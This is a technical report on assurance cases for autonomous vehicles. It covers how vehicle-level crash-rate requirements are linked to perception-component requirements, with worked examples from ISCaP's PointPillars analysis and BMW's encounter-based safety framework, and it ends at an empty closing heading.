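# Assurance cases that link operational requirements to component requirements in autonomous systems

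## What an assurance case has to show

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Nuclear operators, railways and aircraft makers have written safety cases for decades. Developers of autonomous cars, aircraft and robots now write them too, and UN Regulation No. 185, of June 2026, requires makers of automated driving systems to supply one.

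Autonomous systems have requirements at two levels. An operational requirement states what the whole system must achieve in the world when in use, such as staying below a maximum number of deaths per mile or stopping fully before reaching a pedestrian. A component requirement states what one part must achieve at its own inputs and outputs, such as a maximum rate of missed objects for the software that finds objects in camera images. Passengers and regulators care about the operational requirement, but engineers mostly build and test components. The linking argument is the part of the assurance case that explains why the system will meet its operational requirement if its components meet theirs. It holds only within the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light for which the developer designed the system.

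### Testing the whole system

A developer could do without a linking argument by driving the finished vehicle, counting its crashes and comparing the count with the operational requirement. This works for frequent events, but deaths are rarer, so testing for them takes an enormous amount of driving.

If a fleet's true rate is λ deaths per mile, the probability that it drives N miles without a death is about e^(−λN). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%, which is ln 20 / N, or about 3/N. Ten million miles without a death therefore support only the claim that the rate is at most 30 deaths per 100 million miles, which is far higher than the rate for human drivers in the United States.

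The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher, and more if anyone died. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher, again if nobody was injured.

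At the same pace, a larger fleet of 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months. But putting 3,000 driverless cars on public roads is already a deployment, so the results would come too late to inform the decision to deploy. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) similarly argues that an accurate measure of safety may have to wait until a great many of the vehicles are on the road.

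Lorenzo Strigini, a researcher in software reliability, pointed out that the arithmetic also assumes an unchanging system and an unchanging pattern of use. Jones (2025) quoted him in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a mailing list for safety engineers. Developers update their software often, which changes the system, and they move into new cities, which changes the operational profile (the probability distribution of the inputs that the system will meet). Miles driven before a change are still some evidence, but how much is itself a matter for argument.

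Components are much quicker to test. By the same 3/N rule, 30,000 independent trials without a miss show, at 95% confidence, that a detector misses fewer than one object in 10,000, and a computer can run the detector on that many labelled images in a day. This result covers only the detector, so a developer who wants to use it in a claim about road deaths also has to argue how the detector's miss rate relates to those deaths.

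### Claims, arguments and evidence

Early safety laws prescribed a specific remedy after a specific disaster, according to Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015). In 1862 a pump beam broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. Later guidelines instead prescribe work to be done during the product's development. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit rationale for why they are enough. Rushby accepts that this has worked very well for aircraft, but he worries about new kinds of system, which can fail in ways that no past accident has revealed. With an assurance case, the developer chooses the evidence and has to explain why it is sufficient.

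An assurance case starts with a top-level claim, the statement to be shown. An argument step justifies that claim from subclaims, and further steps justify the subclaims. The lowest steps rest on evidence such as test results, analyses, and records of operation.

Tim Kelly and others at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s to draw such arguments. In GSN, a claim is called a goal, an argument step a strategy and an item of evidence a solution, and each is drawn in a different shape. Other shapes hold the context, assumptions and justifications. In an example from the GSN standard that Rushby reproduces, the top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. The goal below it is that the designers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every identified hazard. The strategy is to go through the hazards one at a time, with one goal for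 each, such as that hazard H2 has a probability below one in a million per year. Solutions such as a formal verification and a fault tree analysis (a calculation of how individual failures combine) sit at the bottom. A small ellipse off to the side contains the assumption that the hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways in which the system can lead to harm, found all the hazards. If the analysis missed one, every goal below the strategy can be true while the top goal is false.

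Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), from the London consultancy Adelard, has the same kinds of parts as GSN but gives them plainer names. Its diagrams use different shapes, and the arrows point the other way. The more important difference is that CAE users spell out why each step holds and record the conditions for it in what Adelard calls a side-warrant, while GSN users rely more on the structure of the diagram. The GSN standard lets them connect a goal to its subgoals without a strategy. Rushby objects to this because each reader may then supply a different reason for the step. His objection applies directly to linking arguments, since the reason a GSN author leaves out may be the one that connects the components to the system.

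This step is often a decomposition by component. In an example from Rushby, a system responds within 10 milliseconds if its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, provided that the mechanism connecting them behaves as assumed. The subsystem times add up to at most 9 milliseconds, which leaves one for the connections. Rushby also points out that showing an aircraft's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe doesn't show that the aircraft is safe. Its safety depends on how the parts act together and on what happens around them, so the subclaims for the parts have to be different from the claim for the whole, and someone has to work out what they are.

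In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) applied CAE to self-driving vehicles. They recommended that engineers derive resilience requirements for the transport service before assigning them to vehicles and components. They also judged that structured safety cases in general needed more emphasis on reasoning and evidence.

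### Requirements and the world

Requirements engineers had by then worked out what a complete link looks like. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, set it out on the basis of joint work with Pamela Zave. He separates a computer system, which he calls the machine, from its environment, and uses three kinds of statement:

- R, the requirement, is a condition in the environment that the customer wants to be true.
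- E, the environment assertions (other authors call them domain assumptions), are facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does.
- S, the specification, is a condition on the events and states that machine and environment share, such as the position of a switch.

The engineer's task is to find an S for which

E, S ⊢ R.

The sign ⊢ stands for entailment. Anyone who accepts E and S can derive R by logic, without knowing anything else about the environment. If the derivation needs another fact about the world, that fact belongs in E, where people can check it.

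Jackson's example is a lift. The requirement is that the car stops at the floor where a passenger wants it. The specification is that the machine switches the motor off when the sensor at that floor comes on. Two of the environment assertions are that the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and that the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. The car therefore halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brake wears and the car coasts for 12 inches, it stops almost 4 inches too high, even though the machine still meets its specification.

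For an autonomous vehicle, S becomes a set of component requirements, and E includes road friction, the speed of pedestrians and the habits of other drivers. The scheme is also harder to apply, because Jackson wanted a specification to mention only shared events and states, so that programmers could build the machine without knowing the environment. This works for a lift sensor, which is either on or off, but a camera shares only a grid of brightness values with the road, and nobody can define a pedestrian in those terms. The requirement "report every pedestrian within 90 metres" is therefore partly a statement about the world. In practice, engineers replace it with a requirement they can test, a maximum error rate on a set of labelled images. This adds to E the assumption that the images are representative of what the vehicle will meet.

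Bloomfield and colleagues reached a similar view when they considered verification. They wrote that some learned vision algorithms may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety. Researchers often do verify pointwise robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input leave a network's output the same. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that this gives no support to a claim that the system is robust, so proving this component property does not link it to a system requirement.

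### A truck on a wet road

A small calculation shows a link that breaks. Take a driverless truck that has to stop before any stationary obstacle in its lane. It travels at speed v, its brakes begin to act after a reaction time t, and it then slows at a constant rate a. The distance that it needs is

d = v·t + v²/(2a).

Suppose the truck drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h), reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², which are round numbers chosen for illustration. It covers 12.5 metres before the brakes act and 78 metres while braking, about 91 metres in all. The engineers derive the component requirement that the detector must report every obstacle by the time it is 91 metres away. They test the detector against this requirement, and it passes.

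Then it rains, and the truck can brake at only 2 m/s².

| Road | Reaction time | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 12.5 m | 78 m | 91 m |
| Dry, 4 m/s² | 1.0 s | 25 m | 78 m | 103 m |
| Wet, 2 m/s² | 0.5 s | 12.5 m | 156 m | 169 m |
| Wet, 2 m/s² | 1.0 s | 25 m | 156 m | 181 m |

The detector still reports the obstacle at 91 metres and meets its requirement. But the truck needs 169 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at almost 18 m/s (64 km/h). S holds but R fails because E contained a braking rate that is true only on dry roads. A change of this size is plausible. *Analysis and Evaluation of Real-time and Safety Characteristics of IEEE 802.11p protocol* (2016) uses the same braking formula for cars, with 9 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one.

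The engineers can require a detector with a range of 169 metres, limit the truck to 18 m/s on wet roads so that it can stop within 91 metres, or exclude wet roads from the ODD. Each of the last two options adds a component requirement, because some part of the truck must then determine that the road is wet.

The reaction time in the formula needs as much scrutiny as the braking rate, because papers define it differently. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) defines it as the time the perception software takes to detect and classify an object. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) includes the whole delay until the vehicle responds, and assumes 1 second even though detecting and tracking a road user may take 0.4 seconds or less. Stopping distance should be calculated with the wider definition. If an engineer takes the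 truck's reaction time from the detector's data sheet, and gets 0.5 seconds where the full delay is 1 second, the detection range will be set 12.5 metres too short.

A single range can also hide a gap in one direction. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, modelled a self-driving vehicle with eight sensors and no human fallback. The design met every requirement on overall capability but failed in six cases when they checked front, rear, left and right separately. The largest shortfall was in measuring the relative speed of objects ahead in urban fog after a radar failure. All the input values were invented, so the result is not evidence about real vehicles, but checking only overall capability is an easy mistake to make with real data too.

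### Trace links and linking arguments

Engineering teams keep their requirements in databases and connect them with trace links, which record that two requirements are related. For the truck, a trace link would connect "stop before any stationary obstacle" to "report obstacles by 91 metres". If somebody changes the stopping requirement, engineers can follow the link to the detector requirement, which may have to change too.

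The link between an operational requirement and a component requirement stays the same when the road is wet. It doesn't include speed, reaction time or braking rate, so a reader can't tell from it that rain matters. A linking argument includes all three, along with the formula that relates them. When a manager proposes extending the ODD to rain, an engineer can check each premise and find the one that fails.

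Jackson uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to show the need to define terms exactly, but it also illustrates the difference between a trace link and a linking argument. One contributing cause was a control panel that indicated a valve was closed when it was open. The indicator followed the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not the valve's position. A trace link between "operators must know whether the valve is shut" and "the indicator must follow the current" would have been correct as a record, but only a linking argument would have had to include the assumption that the valve always moves when the current changes.

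Three international standards for road vehicles are relevant here. ISO 26262 requires manufacturers to identify the hazards that malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems can cause, and to derive safety requirements from those hazards, down to the level of hardware and software. ISO 21448 requires them to address hazards that arise without a malfunction, when a sensor or an algorithm is not good enough for the situation or a person misuses the function in a foreseeable way. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers components that use artificial intelligence. It calls for safety requirements on these components, control over the data used to develop them, and an assurance argument that they meet the requirements. The truck's failure in the rain falls under ISO 21448 because nothing on the truck malfunctions.

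### Deductive and inductive steps

An argument step is deductive if the claim must be true whenever the subclaims are true. It is inductive if the subclaims or the evidence make the claim likely without guaranteeing it. The step from the truck's speed, reaction time, braking rate and detection range to the claim that it will stop in time is deductive because it is arithmetic. The step from a hundred braking tests to "this truck brakes at 4 m/s² or better everywhere in its ODD" is inductive, and would still be inductive with more tests.

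Rushby proposes that every step from subclaims to a claim should be deductive, with all doubt confined to the steps from evidence to the lowest claims, where reviewers can weigh it. He argues that reviewers of a deductive step can ask whether the conclusion follows, whereas an inductive step has no agreed test, and authors are tempted to add supporting items just in case. Reviewers also tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe. Rushby calls the proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible.

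The relation E, S ⊢ R is a step of the kind he wants. Any gap in the reasoning can be closed by adding a premise. For example, if a crate could fall off the vehicle 40 metres ahead of the truck, the author can make the step valid again by adding the premise that no obstacle first appears within 91 metres. The case then depends on a statement about traffic that is plainly false on some days. A deductive step forces the author to write the doubtful statement down, but it does not reduce the doubt.

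The crate and rain are both defeaters, specific reasons why a claim or the step that supports it might be wrong. Rushby recommends that reviewers go through the argument step by step, searching for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards.

### Missed objects and false alarms

No detector reports every obstacle, so one premise of the truck's argument is false. Engineers call an output that differs from the true state of the scene a misperception. A false negative, where the detector misses an obstacle, can lead to a collision with that obstacle. A false positive, where it reports an obstacle that is not there, can make the truck brake for no reason and be hit from behind. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, which they do by changing how confident the software must be before it reports an object. A truck that often brakes for no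 reason could therefore easily meet a requirement that limits only false negatives.

The unit of the error rate matters a good deal. A detector that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so one false alarm per million images means about one every 28 hours of driving. At 25 m/s the truck moves 2.5 metres between images, so missing an obstacle in a single image hardly matters, but missing it in twenty in a row means the truck travels 50 metres without detecting it. Two detectors could meet the same component requirement of a 1% miss rate even if one misses obstacles only in scattered single images and the other never reports one obstacle in a hundred at any distance, so that the truck hits it.

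If errors are allowed, "the truck always stops" has to become a claim about how often it fails to stop. To make that claim, engineers need to know how often obstacles appear, how often the detector misses one for long enough to matter, and how often such a miss ends in a crash. Researchers have worked out this kind of chain of conditional probabilities for a car detector based on LiDAR, a laser scanner.

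## A LiDAR car detector and a crash-rate limit

Adelard, the London consultancy that developed CAE, also wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems with machine-learned parts (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021). The templates include sample claims about a self-driving car. One is that the whole vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. Another is that one component, the object detector YOLOv3, correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The templates don't show how the detector's performance affects the crash rate, so a reader can't tell whether 87% is good enough or how much the crash rate would fall if the detector reached 95%.

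Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, used this pair of claims to illustrate a gap in the published work on safety cases for automated driving. Safety cases existed for whole vehicles and for single learned components, but a methodology for machine-learning components did not cover how engineers should derive a component's requirements from the vehicle's. The team, from the University of Waterloo in Canada and the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO, proposed a template for this step called the Integration Safety Case for Perception, or ISCaP (pronounced "ice cap").

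ISCaP follows Rushby's proposal that every step between claims should be deductive. Each claim is an upper limit on a probability, and each step is a formula that computes this limit from the limits on the subclaims. Test results and other data directly support only the lowest-level claims.

### Dividing the risk budget

A LiDAR scanner delivers a series of readings, and the detector turns each reading into a list of objects. One reading and the detector's output for it make up a frame. ISCaP treats driving as a series of states, one per frame, where a state is a snapshot of the vehicle and everything relevant around it. The top claim is

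P(crash caused by misperception) ≤ γ.

P is the probability that a randomly chosen state is a crash caused by the component's errors, and γ is the limit that the vehicle's main safety case sets for this component. The claim assumes that every other part of the vehicle works as designed. Engineers can relax this assumption, for example by allowing the sensor a certain failure rate, but they must then include that rate in the calculation.

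Nobody could test the top claim directly, because it covers every kind of crash that a detector error might cause. Salay and colleagues therefore use the vehicle's hazard analysis to split the claim by hazard. For each hazard, engineers describe a scenario in which some behaviour of the vehicle would cause a crash, and then the sequences of detector errors that would make the vehicle behave that way. For example, a car waiting to turn left at a junction would crash if it turned in front of an oncoming car, and it might make that turn if the detector missed the oncoming car for several frames or reported it in the wrong place. A scenario together with its dangerous error sequences is a hazardous misperception pattern.

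Each pattern gets its own limit, and the limits have to fit within the total:

γ ≥ γ_res + γ₁ + γ₂ + …

This turns γ into a risk budget, a maximum probability of harm that engineers divide among the hazards. If the detector exceeds its share in left turns, they can improve it there or take the difference from another hazard's share. They define the patterns without overlap so that each crash counts once.

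The term γ_res is for crashes that no pattern covers. Evidence for it has to come from an argument that the hazard analysis is complete. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a list of pre-crash situations by NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The list covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles, and the residual would be based on the other 0.6%. As they note, this assumes that data about human drivers apply to automated ones. The situations behind 0.6% of human drivers' crashes might account for a far larger share of an automated car's crashes.

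### From one hazard to a single frame

The limit for one hazard is a product of three numbers:

γᵢ = crash rate × misperception rate × exposure.

- Exposure is how often the scenario occurs, as a probability per state.
- The misperception rate is the probability that the detector produces one of the dangerous error sequences when the scenario occurs.
- The crash rate is the probability that the vehicle crashes when both have happened.

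The assurance case also needs a separate claim that the engineers' description includes every dangerous error sequence. If they missed one, the product of the three numbers is too low even when each number is accurate. They can look for omissions by simulating many random instances of the scenario and checking that each simulated crash contains a sequence from the description.

Engineers can estimate the exposure from traffic data. They can estimate the crash rate by injecting dangerous error sequences into a simulation and counting the crashes, or they can set it to 1, which can only overstate the risk. Normally, only the misperception rate depends on the detector. Developers retrain their detectors often, and each time they need new measurements at the bottom of the argument but can keep its structure and the test data. An exception is a vehicle whose driving compensates for its detector's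 weaknesses, for example by avoiding busy roads, because this changes the exposure.

A good detector rarely produces dangerous sequences of errors, so measuring the misperception rate directly would take a lot of data. But detectors do much worse in some conditions than in others. Engineers therefore split the scenario by conditions that affect perception without constraining how the vehicle drives, such as lighting, rain, or the colour and shape of the other car. To get the overall misperception rate, they multiply the rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs, then add the results. They can get the frequency of rain from weather services and the frequency of unusual colours from car sales statistics.

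Engineers must use the frequency of a condition within the scenario. Rain is more common than average in any scenario with a slippery road, so using its overall frequency would make the result too low. For the truck on the wet road, rain could also shorten the detector's range when the truck needs more distance to stop.

The dangerous events are sequences of errors, but engineers test detectors on single frames, so they need a formula that converts a single-frame error rate into the probability of a dangerous sequence. Salay and colleagues call this formula the linking expression and let it vary with the condition. If raindrops make the detector misplace an oncoming car, the error in each frame is more or less independent of the error in the frame before, but if the error comes from how the car's paint reflects the laser, it will recur in every frame.

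### A metric that counts only dangerous errors

The standard metrics for object detectors count every deviation from the correct answer. Recall, for instance, is the share of all objects that the detector finds, and it falls by the same amount whether the detector misses a car directly ahead or one parked on the far side of the road. ISCaP replaces these metrics with what Salay and colleagues call risk-aware metrics. Engineers collect N test frames from one scenario under one condition, count the frames with an error that can form part of a dangerous sequence, and divide by N:

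m = (frames with a dangerous error) / N.

The published definition of m contains a slip. Its formula counts the frames in which the output is *not* in the set of dangerous errors, but m is an error rate in the rest of the paper and in this report.

A sample of N frames gives only an estimate, so ISCaP adds a margin for sampling error:

limit = m + z·√(m(1 − m)/N).

For a 99% confidence interval, z is 2.58. The formula uses a normal distribution to approximate the binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of errors in N independent trials). Salay and colleagues consider this acceptable when N is above 30. The formula also assumes that the test frames are representative of what the vehicle will encounter.

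A detector has many risk-aware metrics, one for each combination of hazard, condition and type of error. Developers can trace each one up to the top claim and calculate how much of the allowed crash rate it accounts for. They can start from the top claim and work out how good the detector has to be, or start from test results and work out what crash rate they support.

### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues worked through one hazard in full, a stopped car in the vehicle's lane. The detector was PointPillars, a neural network that finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists in LiDAR readings. They tested it on KITTI, a public dataset from the streets around Karlsruhe, Germany. They defined the ODD as the conditions in KITTI, which are clear summer days in a small city. This guarantees a good match between test data and ODD, but a product developer has to start from the ODD and find data to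 match it.

The vehicle drives at up to 11.11 m/s (40 km/h). It brakes at 2.01 m/s² for a comfortable stop and at 2.86 m/s² in an emergency. The detector processes 10 frames a second and passes its results to a tracker. The tracker keeps a record of each nearby road user and drops a car only after nine consecutive misses.

At full speed, the vehicle starts to brake about 35 metres from the stopped car and needs about 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames, to stop four metres short of it. If the tracker loses the car during braking, the vehicle treats the road as clear and accelerates. Salay and colleagues concluded from a physical analysis and simulations that this is most dangerous 19.65 metres from the stopped car, where a 0.48-second interruption in tracking is enough to cause a crash.

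Readers can retrace this result from the published braking rates. At 19.65 metres, the vehicle has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. If it then accelerates for half a second at its maximum of 3.02 m/s², it will be travelling at 9.4 m/s with 15.3 metres left, but even emergency braking from that speed takes 15.6 metres.

At 10 frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. The tracker bridges the first nine misses, so the detector has to miss the car in at least 9 + 5 = 14 frames to cause a crash. Salay and colleagues treat every approach with 14 or more misses as a crash, even if the misses are scattered. This is cautious because the tracker would bridge many scattered misses.

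They then assumed that misses in different frames are independent. If p is the probability of a miss in one frame, the linking expression is the binomial probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames:

P(14 or more misses) = Σₖ C(55, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to k = 55,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. The only condition that they separated out was crowding, which they defined as more than 10 objects within 40 metres. They tested PointPillars on every suitable frame with a car ahead and obtained these figures:

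| Scene | Frames | Car ahead missed | 99% limit on miss rate | Limit on 14 or more misses | Limit on share of scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not crowded | 1,479 | 5.2% | 0.067 | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.973 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 0.110 | 2.06 × 10⁻³ | 0.043 |

The shares of scenes add up to slightly more than 1 because both are upper limits. Multiplying each share by its limit on 14 or more misses, and adding the results, gives the misperception rate:

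0.973 × 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.043 × 2.06 × 10⁻³ = 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per approach.

So the detector causes a crash in at most about one approach in 10,000. To estimate exposure, Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The vehicle covers 1.11 metres per frame, so the probability that a given state ends an approach is 1.11/500, or 0.0022. With the crash rate set to 1, the limit for this hazard is 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ per state.

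### One crash every 5,000 kilometres

The paper gives the result as a probability per state, which is hard to compare with other figures. The conversions and checks from here to the discussion of BMW are not in the paper, but they need only its published figures. With one approach every 500 metres and at most 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per approach, the limit is about one crash per 5,000 kilometres, or one every 125 hours at 40 km/h. In the units of the Adelard template, that is about 320 crashes per million miles from a single hazard, more than three times the template's allowance of 89.

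The same calculation can also turn a crash-rate limit into a requirement on the detector. If a developer allotted the whole allowance of 89 crashes per million miles to collisions with stopped cars, the limit would be one such crash per 18,000 kilometres, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. On the same assumptions, the detector could then miss the car ahead in at most about 7.2% of frames. PointPillars meets this requirement in uncrowded scenes, where the upper bound on its miss rate is 6.7%, but not in crowded scenes, where it is 11%. The 87% figure for traffic lights was not linked to a crash-rate limit in this way.

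The figure of 5,000 kilometres is an upper limit on the crash rate, and several of the assumptions behind it are cautious. Few cities have a stopped car at every intersection, the vehicle often drives more slowly than 40 km/h, and the assumed emergency braking is weak for a car on a dry road. But the figure covers only one hazard. Salay and colleagues left γ_res as an unknown in the final formula, so they did not derive a limit for the detector as a whole. They also assumed that the detector gets the position and speed of each detected car right. False alarms would need a separate pattern.

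The requirement on the detector depends heavily on the tracker. If the tracker dropped a car after five consecutive misses instead of nine, 10 misses would be enough for a crash. With the same detector and test results, the limit would rise to 0.0064 per approach, or about one crash every 78 kilometres, which is more than 60 times worse. A team might shorten the tracker's memory in this way to get rid of false alarms sooner. ISCaP at least makes the dependence visible, because the argument includes the nine-frame figure and somebody can check it.

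### The 67 crowded frames

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the limit (8.86 × 10⁻⁵ of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵). Salay and colleagues treated them separately because they assumed the detector would miss more cars in a crowd. In the test, it missed slightly fewer, 4.5% compared with 5.2% in other scenes. Crowded scenes make up most of the limit only because the test included so few of them, which makes the margin for sampling error large.

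A developer could therefore lower the limit considerably by collecting more data. If the detector had the same miss rate of 4.5% on 1,479 crowded frames, the limit on that rate would be 5.9% instead of 11%, and the limit for the hazard would fall to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per approach, or one crash per 44,000 kilometres. Labelling the extra frames would take some days, and the detector would not need to change.

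But the formula for the margin uses a normal approximation, which is poor here even though N is above 30, because a miss rate of 4.5% in 67 frames is only three misses. The exact binomial method gives an upper limit of about 15.4% at the same confidence, compared with 11% from the approximation. The linking expression magnifies this difference. At 15.4%, the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames is 0.036, 18 times higher than at 11%. The limit for the whole hazard becomes 0.0016 per approach, or about one crash every 320 kilometres.

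Salay and colleagues acknowledge that ISCaP needs a more systematic treatment of confidence. They use 99% intervals for the miss rates and the frequency of crowded scenes, but they attach no confidence to the final figure, and safety researchers disagree on whether a single number can express confidence in a whole argument. Salay and colleagues also say the treatment of ordinary scenes needs improvement. The study counts every scene that is not crowded as normal, including any with unusual conditions that nobody thought to separate out.

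### Cars that the detector keeps missing

The assumption that misses are independent matters more than any of this. If it were true, the tracker would lose a car in only about one uncrowded approach in a billion, because at a miss rate of 6.7% the probability of nine misses in a row from any given frame is 0.067⁹, or about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. In practice, then, the danger comes almost entirely from cars that the detector keeps missing, perhaps because they have an odd shape or a dark, unreflective surface, and the independence assumption excludes these cars.

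Salay and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They consider independence between frames appropriate for typical cars, but expect that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will miss it in all later frames. They propose separate linking expressions for typical and unusual cars, but their study uses one for all cars, so the published limit doesn't account for these repeated misses.

Under the opposite assumption, a car missed in one frame is missed in every frame of the approach, so the probability of a crash equals the single-frame miss rate. Weighted over the two kinds of scene, the limit is then about 0.07 per approach, which is 700 times the published figure and equivalent to one crash every 7 kilometres. Nobody would expect PointPillars to be that bad, but the test can't rule it out, because a single-frame miss rate doesn't distinguish scattered misses from persistent ones.

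Misses would cause more crashes if they always came in groups of exactly 14, just enough for a crash, than under complete persistence. An approach contains on average at most 55 × 0.07, or about 3.8, misses, so groups of 14 would cause a crash in up to 27% of approaches.

| Change to the calculation | Limit per approach | One crash per |
|---|---|---|
| None, as published | 0.0001 | 5,000 km |
| 1,479 crowded frames with the same miss rate | 0.000011 | 44,000 km |
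| Exact limit for the 67 crowded frames | 0.0016 | 320 km |
| Tracker drops a car after 5 misses | 0.0064 | 78 km |
| A car missed once is missed throughout | 0.07 | 7 km |
| Misses come in groups of exactly 14 | 0.27 | 1.8 km |

The earlier *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) bounds the crash rate of a simple automated braking system without the independence assumption. If a crash requires the detector to miss an object in every frame of a series, the probability of a crash can't exceed the lowest miss probability among those frames, however the misses depend on each other. Suppose, for illustration, that a vehicle meets 0.01 objects per kilometre and that its detector misses an object with a probability of at most 0.001. The collision rate would then be at most one per 100,000 kilometres.

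This bound is safe but strict. It doesn't account for the many chances a detector has to see an object, so the detector has to be nearly as reliable in a single frame as the vehicle has to be over a whole approach. For PointPillars it would give the same 0.07 as complete persistence. To meet the allowance of 89 crashes per million miles, the detector could miss the car ahead in only about 0.003% of frames, compared with 7.2% under the independence assumption. The same operational requirement therefore leads to component requirements that differ by a factor of more than 2,000, depending on an assumption that single-frame tests can't check.

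Vaicenavicius and colleagues also distinguish conditions on a component that are sufficient for the vehicle to be safe from those that are only necessary. Necessary conditions are useful early in development. If a detector fails one, the vehicle can't meet its operational requirement, so the developer can stop before paying to test the whole vehicle. Salay and colleagues considered the study similar in spirit to their own, but limited because it used an idealised scenario and did not account for the conditions that make perception worse.

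A developer can avoid both extremes by testing on whole approaches. If about 30,000 recorded approaches to different cars included none with 14 or more misses, the developer could conclude from the 3/N rule, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such approaches is below one in 10,000, without assuming anything about how misses within an approach depend on each other. At one approach every 500 metres, this takes 15,000 kilometres of driving, which is realistic. The test covers one hazard in one set of conditions, and a target ten times stricter would need ten times as many approaches.

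### Testing by encounter at BMW

BMW took roughly this route for the Personal Pilot L3, its first system that lets the driver look away from the road. The system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind its development and approval. The numbers in the paper's examples were chosen to explain the method, so they don't measure how safe BMW's cars are.

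Their budget starts from the injury and death rates of human drivers in the same conditions. In the main example, human drivers have 10 fatal injuries per billion hours. One hazard is a car that has stopped between two lanes, so that the vehicle in front steers around it and the automated car has to react. The rate of deaths from this hazard is

scenarios per hour × probability of wrong behaviour × probability of a collision × probability of death.

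The scenario occurs once in 50 hours, a collision is certain if the car doesn't react, and one collision in ten is fatal. Werling and colleagues allow this hazard one death per billion hours, a tenth of the total rate for human drivers. The probability of wrong behaviour can then be at most 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1), which is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter.

To show this by testing the whole car, a developer would need about two million encounters without a failure. This figure uses the Bayesian estimate (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), which is less strict than the 3/N rule. Werling and colleagues instead propose three separate channels, one each for a camera, a radar and a LiDAR scanner, with emergency braking whenever at least two request it. Suppose the channels fail 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. Their estimated failure probabilities are then 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and if they fail independently,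 the probability that at least two fail together is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the combined system would take about 100,000 encounters, far more than the channel tests need. However, the estimate is still 22 times the target of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Here each trial is a complete encounter, in which a channel either detects the obstacle in time or doesn't. The data already include misses that persist from frame to frame, so nobody has to assume how misses in different frames depend on each other. The drawback is that BMW's engineers have to collect encounters on the road, or stage rare scenarios on a test track, instead of just running the detector on labelled images.

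The independence problem also arises between the sensors. Werling and colleagues point out that both radar and LiDAR software can have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from the background. If both missed the obstacle for this reason in one encounter in 10,000, the vote would fail about ten times as often as calculated, and a test of 1,000 encounters would have only about a 10% chance of including such a case. To address this, Werling and colleagues train the channels on separate data and measure performance separately for each scenario. They also model the shared causes they can identify with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities directly affect which others, with a probability distribution for each. The model does not include shared causes that nobody has identified.

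They also treat the distance at which a channel detects the obstacle as a continuous quantity. In ISCaP's study, an approach ends either safely or in a crash. But a late detection may still let the car brake from 60 to 20 km/h before impact, and the network includes this effect, along with the vehicles' masses and the risk of injury at each speed. In the example, a simulation of 100,000 encounters gave 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours from this hazard alone, about seven times the rate for human drivers from all hazards combined.

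The engineers in the example traced most of the risk to the car's own speed. They decided against a lower top speed because it would have made the system much less useful. The fleet data showed that cars stop between lanes when the next lane is congested, so the engineers limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it, setting the limit so that the total risk stayed within budget. Linking the detector to the injury rate led them to change how the car drives instead of changing the detector.

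### What the standards leave open

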